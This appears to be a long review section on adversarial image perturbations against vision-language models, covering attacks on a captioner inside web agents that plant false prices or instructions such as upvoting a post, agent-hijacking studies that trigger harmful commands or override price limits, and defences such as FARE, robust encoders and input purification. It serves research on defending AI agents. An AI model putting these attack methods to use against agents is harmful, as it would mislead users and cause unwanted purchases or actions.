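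In a further test, hiding those patches damaged LLaVA's captions more than hiding random ones. This is unsurprising because the patches show the things the caption names. The overlap figures are more interesting, but maps of which parts of an image most affect a network's output are rough, and a low overlap may partly reflect differences in how the maps were computed.

Yuan and colleagues start from nearly the opposite idea, that models share an "intrinsic visual focus" which the quickly varying components capture. Their main evidence is that the attack works better with those components than without them, by about 6 points on GPT-5.4 and 3 points on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gradient filter helped on GPT-5.4 and Claude. On Gemini, success was higher without it (53.1% compared with 50.8%), although they describe its effect there as a marginal gain. Improvements of this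 size are useful to an attacker, but they could occur even if the proposed explanation were wrong.

Jia and colleagues give a proof that pairing similar clusters transfers better than matching every cluster with every other. The proof assumes that making corresponding parts of the pictures more alike also moves the victim model towards the target, and that making other parts alike moves it less or in the wrong direction. This assumption is what needs to be established for a closed model, and nobody outside the company can compute the gradients needed to check it.

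## A captioner inside a web agent

A web agent operates a browser for a user, so a wrong image description can lead it to buy the wrong item. At each step, a VLM receives the user's request, a screenshot and a text listing of the page, and outputs an action, such as a click on a numbered button. Some agents also include a small public captioner. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024), Wu, Koh and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker fools this captioner. Their revised paper, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ICLR in 2025. The two versions report different success rates for what appear to be the same experiments.

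### Why a large model gets a small helper

A shopping page can contain twenty small pictures crowded between buttons and text, and these pictures are hard to make out in a screenshot. In *VisualWebArena*, Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran a public captioner on each picture and added the captions to the text listing. This raised the success rate of a text-only GPT-4 agent from 7.25% to 12.75%, and they kept the captions for agents that also saw screenshots. Using the large closed model to write the captions would require an extra paid call for every picture, and 70% of the pages in Wu and colleagues' tests had more than ten pictures.

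The captioner's weights are public, so Wu and colleagues could use PGD to make it produce a caption they chose, much as Schlarmann and Hein had done with OpenFlamingo. The large model then receives the false caption as ordinary text alongside the user's request, so the attacker doesn't need access to the large model's weights.

The captioner also describes a picture without regard to what the user wants, so an attacker has much less need to guess the prompt. When Wu and colleagues repeated successful attacks with a different user request, between 67% and 87% worked again, depending on the large model.

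A caption can also convey claims that a picture can't. In one target text, a jet ski cost $500 instead of the listed $3,500 and was the cheapest item on the page. Other target texts were instructions, for example to upvote a post before doing anything else.

### Two hundred hand-made tasks

VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three self-hosted websites: a shop, a classifieds site and a Reddit-style forum. Wu and colleagues used it to build VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks. Each task has a user's request, a starting page, an item the attacker can alter, the attacker's goal, and a script that checks whether the agent achieved that goal.

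The attacks have two types of goal. "Illusioning" makes the agent misjudge a property of an item, such as its colour or price. "Misdirection" makes it pursue a different goal from the user's, such as adding a product to the cart or posting a comment.

The attacker is an ordinary seller or forum user who can change each pixel value in one of their own pictures by at most 16/256. That picture fills less than 5% of the screenshot. An attack succeeds only if the agent's answer or the final state of the website matches the attacker's goal.

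Two design choices make the agent look more capable than it normally is. The researchers kept only tasks that the best agent, GPT-4V with a captioner, had already completed, which was just 17% of the full benchmark. They also started each run on the page with the altered picture. The success rates therefore apply to agents that can do the task and are certain to see the picture.

### Three ways to handle captions

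The first version of the paper compared agents with a public captioner, with no captions, and with captions written by the large model itself. The success rates for illusioning goals are below, with figures in brackets showing how often the agent completed the user's request without an attack.

| Large model | Public captioner | No captions | Its own captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% (82%) | 21% (60%) | 43% (77%) |
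| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% (62%) | 12% (44%) | 32% (64%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% (61%) | 18% (46%) | 26% (62%) |
| GPT-4o | 48% (74%) | 18% (73%) | 34% (74%) |

The attack also differs between columns. The public-captioner column shows results for the white-box attack on that captioner, while the other two show results for perturbations computed on surrogate CLIP encoders. Images made to fool the public captioner succeeded only 5% or 6% of the time against agents that wrote their own captions.

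The ICLR version reports lower success rates than the first version, which seems to be because it pools both types of goal, illusioning and misdirection. Attacks on GPT-4o succeed 31% of the time with the public captioner, 19% with GPT-4o's own captions and 10% without captions. The often-quoted 67% is for GPT-4V with an attacked captioner. In the first version, misdirection through the captioner succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4V and 11% on GPT-4o. Averaging these with the illusioning rates gives 66% and about 30%, close to the later 67% and 31%. By the same arithmetic, the CLIP attack almost never achieved misdirection, which makes sense because it's hard to put an instruction into an image's embedding.

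The 67% figure depended on white-box access to the captioner. The ICLR abstract describes these as attacks on agents that use black-box models, which is accurate only for the large model.

### A strong model that trusts a weak one

Wu and colleagues also showed GPT-4V the perturbed pictures on their own. It described 95% of them correctly and never produced the attacker's text. Yet with the false caption in its input, the GPT-4V agent usually did what the attacker wanted. The large model could recognise the picture, but it relied on the text when the two disagreed. (Inside the agent, it saw the picture as a small part of a screenshot, where the disagreement would have been harder to notice.)

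In the ICLR version, inserting false text directly into a listing succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 31% for the captioner attack. By targeting the captioner, an attacker who could change only an image succeeded about three-quarters as often as one who could add text to the listing.

Removing the captioner prevents this attack, but GPT-4V's success rate on ordinary requests fell from 82% to 60% without it. Part of that drop may come from the choice of tasks, since GPT-4V with a captioner had already completed all of them once. GPT-4o's success rate fell by only one percentage point, so it gained little from the captioner on these tasks.

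Letting the large model write its own captions restored most of the lost performance, but the CLIP attack then succeeded about twice as often on GPT-4V as it did without captions. Captioning shows the model each picture separately instead of as a small part of a page. In a simplified test, the CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was small relative to the screenshot and other text described it correctly. It succeeded 55% of the time with a larger picture, a smaller screenshot and no such text.

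### Tracing an error through the agent

The ICLR version introduces a method for locating where an attack gains or loses strength. It draws the agent as a graph in which each component is a node and each arrow carries one component's output to the next. An arrow e has the weight

λ(e) = E[ AdvIn(c) ]

where c is the caption, action or other output that passes along it. AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success rate that c could cause if nobody attacked any later component, and E is the average over runs.

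Suppose 80% of captions push the agent towards the attacker's goal and the large model acts on half of those. The caption arrow then has a weight of 0.8, and the action arrow has half that, 0.4. The caption weight doesn't depend on how many of those captions the large model acts on, so researchers can reuse it when they switch to a different model, which might act on all of them.

With GPT-4o and the public captioner, the weight fell from 0.92 for captions to 0.31 for actions. With GPT-4o's own captions, it fell from 0.38 to 0.19. GPT-4o thus acted on about a third of the public captioner's false captions and half of its own. This may be because many of the public captioner's captions contained instructions, which GPT-4o seldom followed. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained the model to give instructions from untrusted text a lower priority.

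### Reflection and search

Agents often do better on ordinary tasks if they check their work, so Wu and colleagues added two kinds of checking to the GPT-4o agent with a captioner. In a reflexion agent, an evaluator reviews the finished attempt and either accepts it or writes a comment for the large model to use in one more attempt. In a tree-search agent, the large model proposes several actions at each step, and a value function scores them to select one.

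The researchers gave each component either true or false captions to see what the checking contributed:

| Who receives the false caption | Reflexion agent | Tree-search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model that chooses or proposes actions | 25% | 26% |
| Only the evaluator or value function | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |

Without either addition, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. An evaluator with true captions rejected some bad attempts. In 18% of runs it accepted an attempt that served the attacker, and second attempts added another 7%. With false captions, it accepted more of these attempts and sometimes wrote comments that steered the next attempt towards the attacker's goal.

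The row with false captions for both is the realistic case for an agent with a single captioner, because every component would receive the same caption. A checker helps only if it has a separate, reliable view of the page.

The effects are modest. On 200 tasks, a rise from 31% to 36% is ten more successful attacks, and each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that additional reasoning steps degrade robustness in the configurations tested, but they improved it in some of those configurations.

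### Checking captions against pictures

Warning GPT-4o to trust images over text and ignore planted instructions did not reduce the attack's success rate, even when it was also told to stop if it noticed a conflict. Paraphrasing untrusted text lowered the rate from 31% to 27.5%.

A consistency check worked much better. The large model captioned each picture itself, and its caption replaced the public captioner's if the two disagreed. This cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero, but it requires all the extra calls to the large model that the public captioner was meant to avoid.

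The check is also vulnerable to the CLIP attack, which made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions adversarial. That rate is an upper limit only for the attack Wu and colleagues ran, though they treat it as a limit on how often a determined attacker could succeed.

### Perturbed images and agents in 2026

Most of the 2026 results on agents come from white-box attacks on open models:

- Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, attacked the model that chooses the action, so that the browser would click on the attacker's item. Their method is called WebMirage.
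- Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, put a perturbed 700 × 500 pixel image on web pages to make agents that control a whole computer run harmful commands. They allowed changes of about 32 levels, twice the usual budget in this group.
- Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, tested two shopping agents with white-box attacks and with CLIP surrogates.
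- Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, made shopping agents disregard a price limit.

| Study | White-box success | Success without the victim's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 91.9% | 4.5–23.8% on other model families |
| Liu and colleagues | 20.3% | – |
| Paredes La Torre, LLaVA-1.5 | 52.6% and 53.8% | 66.9% |
| Paredes La Torre, Qwen2.5-VL | 6.5% and 7.7% | 15.5% |
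| Qian and Kang | about 80% | 35–41% |

These rates measure different outcomes. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the computer in the intended way, such as by deleting a folder. The model's output contained the target command in 84.5% of cases, and the agent's software recognised the output as the target action in 47.0%, but the computer changed as intended in only 20.3%.

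Paredes La Torre defines success as the agent buying the attacker's product, but the published rates equal 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include ordinary mistakes. On unaltered pages, the LLaVA agent made such mistakes 9.8% of the time and the Qwen agent 1.7%. The CLIP surrogates also closely resembled LLaVA's own encoder.

Han and colleagues measured their 91.9% success rate on page layouts they had also used to compute the perturbations. On new layouts, the rate for one of their agents fell by 2 to 8 points. They also re-tested the captioner attack on VisualWebArena's shopping site and found success rates of only 8.9% and 9.3%. Stricter scoring can't fully explain why these rates are lower than the earlier ones, since Wu and colleagues had also checked the state of the website. However, Han and colleagues used a different large model, CogVLM, which had completed only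 0.33% of VisualWebArena's original tasks, and their attacker's goal was always a click on one particular item.

The consistency check barely affected WebMirage, lowering its success rate from 91.9% to 90.5%. The check looks for false captions, but WebMirage can change the agent's choice of action directly, without a false caption. Replacing the page's simple item labels with random codes cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7% in one set of tests, but the agents then completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks.

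Evidence on closed models is more limited. Qian and Kang's 35–41% figure comes from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, and each model only had to pick a position on a simplified page in a single turn. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) also needs no access to the victim's weights. It uses three CLIP surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255 to target an agent's long-term memory, where a false description could affect later decisions.

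Qian and Kang found that more robust image encoders only partly reduced their attack's success rate. Adding a step that verifies the agent's choice before it acts lowered the rate to below 10%, but the combination somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered pages.

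## Retraining the image encoder to resist perturbations

Most attacks on VLMs described so far corrupt what the image encoder passes to the language model, so an encoder that resists perturbations should help protect every model built on it. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) retrained CLIP's image encoder and used it to replace the original in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, leaving the rest of each VLM unchanged. The retraining took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

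### Holding the embedding in place

Their method is called FARE, for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings. Let φ₀ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and φ the copy being retrained. For training images xᵢ, FARE solves this min-max problem:

minimise over φ: Σᵢ max ‖φ(zᵢ) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖₂², where the maximum is over all zᵢ with ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Ten PGD steps approximate the inner maximum by searching for the perturbed picture whose embedding from the new encoder is furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. Suppose the original encoder gives a picture of a bus the embedding (3, 4), and the worst perturbation found moves the new encoder's output to (0, 8). The squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, and the training step changes the new encoder's weights to move its output for that perturbed picture back towards (3, 4).

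FARE needs no labels because the original encoder, which stays frozen, supplies the target embedding for each picture. If the loss instead compared the new encoder only with itself, training could produce a useless encoder that is perfectly robust because it gives every picture the same embedding.

The same loss keeps the encoder compatible with existing VLMs. The unperturbed picture is one of the permitted zᵢ, so its new embedding is at least as close to its old one as the worst perturbed picture's embedding is. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give clean training pictures exactly their old embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if an embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/‖φ₀(x)‖. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

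This argument doesn't fully cover the VLMs, however. CLIP's encoder outputs one vector for the whole picture and others for its patches. The researchers computed the loss only on the whole-picture vector, which saves memory, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use the patch vectors. Whether the swap works therefore has to be tested.

### TeCoA and its class labels

The earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder as an ImageNet classifier. Its inner attack maximises, and its training minimises,

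−log( exp(f_y) / Σₖ exp(fₖ) ), where fₖ = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))

Here ψ is CLIP's text encoder, tₖ is a text such as "A photo of a bus", and y is the correct class. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), TeCoA uses texts because ordinary adversarial training broke CLIP's link between images and text.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two ways TeCoA can still damage that link. The loss involves only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort embeddings in ways that matter for other text. For instance, a red bus and a blue bus have the same label, so nothing in the loss preserves the color difference a captioner would need. The loss also doesn't depend on the embedding's length. Multiplying the embedding (3, 4) by ten leaves every cosine unchanged, but a VLM that uses the raw embedding receives numbers ten times as large as those it learned from.

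The measured drift fits this criticism. On clean ImageNet pictures, TeCoA trained at 4/255 moved embeddings by a mean squared distance of 292.7, compared with 47.6 for FARE. Attacks at 4/255 raised these figures to 335.0 and 81.9, so most of TeCoA's distortion came from the retraining. FARE was bound to do well on this measure because it is trained to minimise it, so tests on VLMs are better evidence.

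TeCoA seems to have been trained well enough for a fair comparison. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that the original version used only two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, and that the settings chosen by Schlarmann and colleagues work better. At 1/255, those settings raised a small TeCoA model's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 35.8% to 53.2%.

### Captions and answers under attack

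The researchers trained encoders with both methods at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, then attacked each VLM using gradients through the whole model, including the new encoder. Each attack covered 500 samples per dataset. The scores are CIDEr for COCO and accuracy for VQAv2.

| VLM and encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
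| LLaVA 7B, original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA 7B, TeCoA at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| LLaVA 7B, FARE at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA 7B, FARE at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| OpenFlamingo 9B, original CLIP | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 48.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenFlamingo 9B, TeCoA at 4/255 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 44.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
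| OpenFlamingo 9B, FARE at 2/255 | 79.1 | 34.2 | 19.5 | 47.0% | 24.0% | 17.2% |
| OpenFlamingo 9B, FARE at 4/255 | 74.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 46.1% | 23.6% | 21.0% |

FARE's clearest advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. Under attack, FARE does better on captioning, but the two are about equal on VQAv2. Neither makes a VLM robust in the everyday sense. Even with the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA loses 60% of its caption score under perturbations of up to 4/255, the limit used to train the encoder.

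These scores would have been much higher under an older test. On 200 COCO pictures at 2/255, OpenFlamingo with the stronger FARE encoder scored 67.9 under the attack that Schlarmann and Hein had used in 2023, but only 30.4 under the new sequence of attacks. The new sequence was also faster, because it ran its slow high-precision steps only on pictures that had withstood the quicker ones.

Targeted attacks fared far worse against the new encoders. The researchers tried to make LLaVA output six target texts, including false financial news and a link to a website, on 25 pictures each:

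| LLaVA's encoder | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE at 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA or FARE at 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

The attack ran for 10,000 steps, which matters because 500 steps succeeded only 59.3% of the time on the original encoder at 2/255. The abstract's claim that such attacks "are no longer possible" after the swap is too strong, because no successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and a better attack might succeed more often.

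### The cost on ordinary pictures

With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA's clean score fell by 11% on COCO and by 26% (from 37.1% to 27.6%) on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture. With the version trained at 2/255, the scores fell by about 5% on COCO and 14% on TextVQA. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were present. On POPE, a test of such hallucinations, the stronger encoder lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84.5 to 76.3.

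CLIP's average accuracy as a classifier on 13 datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with FARE at 4/255 and to 54.2% with TeCoA. Some losses were severe, such as on satellite photographs, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE.

Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that FARE doesn't harm a VLM's reasoning, because LLaVA's ScienceQA accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 62.3%. This is weak evidence, since the text of a ScienceQA question is often enough to answer it, as Cui and colleagues had pointed out.

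Other fine-tuning methods differ from FARE in what they preserve or what they train on. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that matches the original model's predictions instead of its embeddings. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues against relying on a classification dataset and trains on pictures and captions from the web. Like FARE, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) retrains CLIP's encoder once and puts it into LLaVA.

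### Adversarial pretraining at web scale

FARE makes only two passes over ImageNet, which keeps compute low but also limits robustness. For *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), Malik, Shamshad and colleagues instead started with encoders of up to a billion parameters that other researchers had trained adversarially on web-scale data. These encoders don't produce CLIP's embeddings, so the team had to train LLaVA's connecting network and language model to use them.

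Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP-type model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start. Training processed about 5.8 billion samples and took around a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. In a second stage, they trained LLaVA itself on pictures perturbed to make it predict the wrong next word. This stage depended on the first, because the same training ruined a LLaVA that used the ordinary CLIP encoder.

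Both groups attacked their finished models directly, using the models' own gradients, so these are attacks on the defences themselves. The COCO scores are:

| Test and model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues: original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Malik and colleagues: FARE at 4/255 | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Malik and colleagues: Robust-LLaVA, largest encoder | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 |
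| Wang and colleagues: original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Wang and colleagues: FARE at 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| Wang and colleagues: ΔCLIP encoder | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| Wang and colleagues: ΔCLIP and perturbed LLaVA training at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

FARE's scores differ so much between the two tests that the other models shouldn't be compared across them. Within each test, the encoders from large-scale adversarial training score far higher, but they are also larger than FARE's and learned from more data. ΔCLIP takes larger images as well.

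Wang and colleagues say their models are the first robust VLMs to be as helpful as ordinary ones on clean data. This is nearly true of the ΔCLIP version, which scored 75.9% on VQAv2 and 45.1% on TextVQA, compared with 76.6% and 46.1% for an ordinary LLaVA at the same image resolution. The most robust version scored lower, at 69.4% and 38.9%. Robust-LLaVA lost more of its ability to read text, scoring 24.3% on TextVQA compared with 44.1% for the ordinary model.

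Malik and colleagues also tested adding a warning to the prompt, which had seemed to help in the study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Under the stronger attacks, no prompt change raised the ordinary LLaVA's COCO score at 4/255 above 5.3.

### Cleaning the picture at test time

An input-cleaning defence leaves the model unchanged and alters each picture before the encoder receives it. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, gives the usual reasons for avoiding retraining: it takes a lot of computation and may not protect against every attack.

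The defence in *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) is based on how encoders divide pictures into patches. LLaVA's encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide. When the researchers shifted perturbed pictures by three pixels, moving the pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge, the attack lost much of its effect. A shift of 14 pixels helped much less, because it moved whole patches without changing their contents. SmoothShift therefore averages neighbouring pixels and then shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a random amount.

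Their main test computed perturbations on LLaVA without any defence and then cleaned the pictures. These are some of the COCO scores:

| Treatment of the picture | Clean | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 15.0 | 2.7 |
| SmoothShift | 114.3 | 101.9 | 83.5 |
| Frequency compression | 115.4 | 91.8 | 73.1 |
| AOM, which adds Gaussian noise | 112.0 | 88.4 | 12.3 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 114.5 | 81.7 | 41.6 |
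| F3 | 100.7 | 68.9 | 41.0 |
| DBD | 114.9 | 19.4 | 4.9 |

Doing well against an attacker who doesn't expect the defence proves little. Total-variation smoothing still looks like a good defence in this test and beats some much newer ones, yet it comes from the 2018 paper on input transformations, and Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of that paper's defence to 0% with an attack designed for it. DBD, which *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) proposes for models such as CLIP, hardly helped LLaVA even against an attacker who didn't expect it.

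Robust-LLaVA scored 76.5 at 4/255 in the same comparison, well below SmoothShift. The ranking is unfair to Robust-LLaVA, though, because it evidently faced a white-box attack and the cleaning methods did not. Its score is almost exactly what it got when Malik and colleagues attacked it directly.

Chen and colleagues tested SmoothShift against attacks designed for it, on 500 TextVQA samples, apparently at 2/255 and 4/255. The attacks computed gradients through the cleaning steps and averaged them over random settings, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for randomised defences. This partly defeated SmoothShift. Accuracy stayed above the undefended model's, but it generally fell further as the attack averaged over more settings, so an attack that used more computation might lower it again. The high scores at 16/255 come only from attacks that were not designed for the defence.

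Other methods clean pictures with a diffusion model. They add enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then use the model to reconstruct the picture by removing the noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation effective, but too much destroys the picture's content. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffCAP, which chooses the amount of noise for each picture. It adds noise in small steps and compares the picture's embeddings before and after each step. Once their cosine similarity passes a threshold, it stops adding noise and removes it.

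Fu and colleagues prove that adding enough noise restores the right classification, with an argument like that for randomised smoothing. The proof assumes that the classifier favours the right class at every noise level. This can hardly hold for every picture at the highest levels, where the picture is almost pure noise. The theorem also covers only the classification of the noisy picture, not the reconstruction or a VLM's sentences.

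Diffusion cleaning can also be slow. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) reports that DiffPure, an older method, takes nearly 50 times as long as running a VLM with 7 billion parameters. F3 is a faster alternative, and its designers tested it against an adaptive version of AutoAttack and against attacks not designed to counter it.

### Is a robust encoder enough?

The main argument for a robust encoder is that one training run can protect many models. FARE's encoder worked in two VLMs with different language models and different ways of connecting them to the encoder. A robust encoder also protects a model whatever the user asks. In one test, Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA pictures perturbed at 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo. LLaVA's COCO score fell to 25.5 with the original encoder but was 108.8 with the stronger FARE encoder, so the perturbations had no visible effect on the FARE version.

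VLMs that share an encoder also share its remaining weaknesses. Those pictures were made to fool the original CLIP, but FARE's weights are public too, so an attacker can compute perturbations on them directly. A perturbation that succeeds may well work on other VLMs with the same encoder.

The protection also weakens when perturbations exceed the budget used in training. Wang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on LLaVA, using ten pictures for each of six target texts. With FARE trained at 4/255, the attack never succeeded at 4/255, but it succeeded 65.0% of the time at 16/255, the budget used in recent attacks on closed models. At 16/255, it succeeded 3.3% of the time against their own most robust model. Chen and colleagues found that even Robust-LLaVA's COCO score dropped to 2.3 at 32/255, hardly better than the undefended model's 1.7.

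All these encoders were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and other changes to a picture can hurt them more than they hurt an ordinary encoder. Malik and colleagues added increasingly thick artificial fog to COCO pictures. From the lightest fog to the heaviest, LLaVA's caption score fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 57% with Robust-LLaVA's encoder and 84% with FARE. However, robust encoders lost less than CLIP under JPEG compression.

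A robust encoder must also be the only route from the image to the language model. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both their robust encoder and the ordinary CLIP, it scored 18.1 on COCO under attack at 4/255, compared with 93.2 with the robust encoder alone. An agent that also reads captions from an unprotected captioner would have a similar vulnerability.

How much the limited budget matters depends on whether anyone looks at the picture. Wang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on robust models were easier to see, and some at 16/255 seemed to contain parts of the target text as visible shapes. That is a serious obstacle for the third party who wants to deceive an honest user without being noticed, but much less of one when a program processes the picture and nobody checks it.
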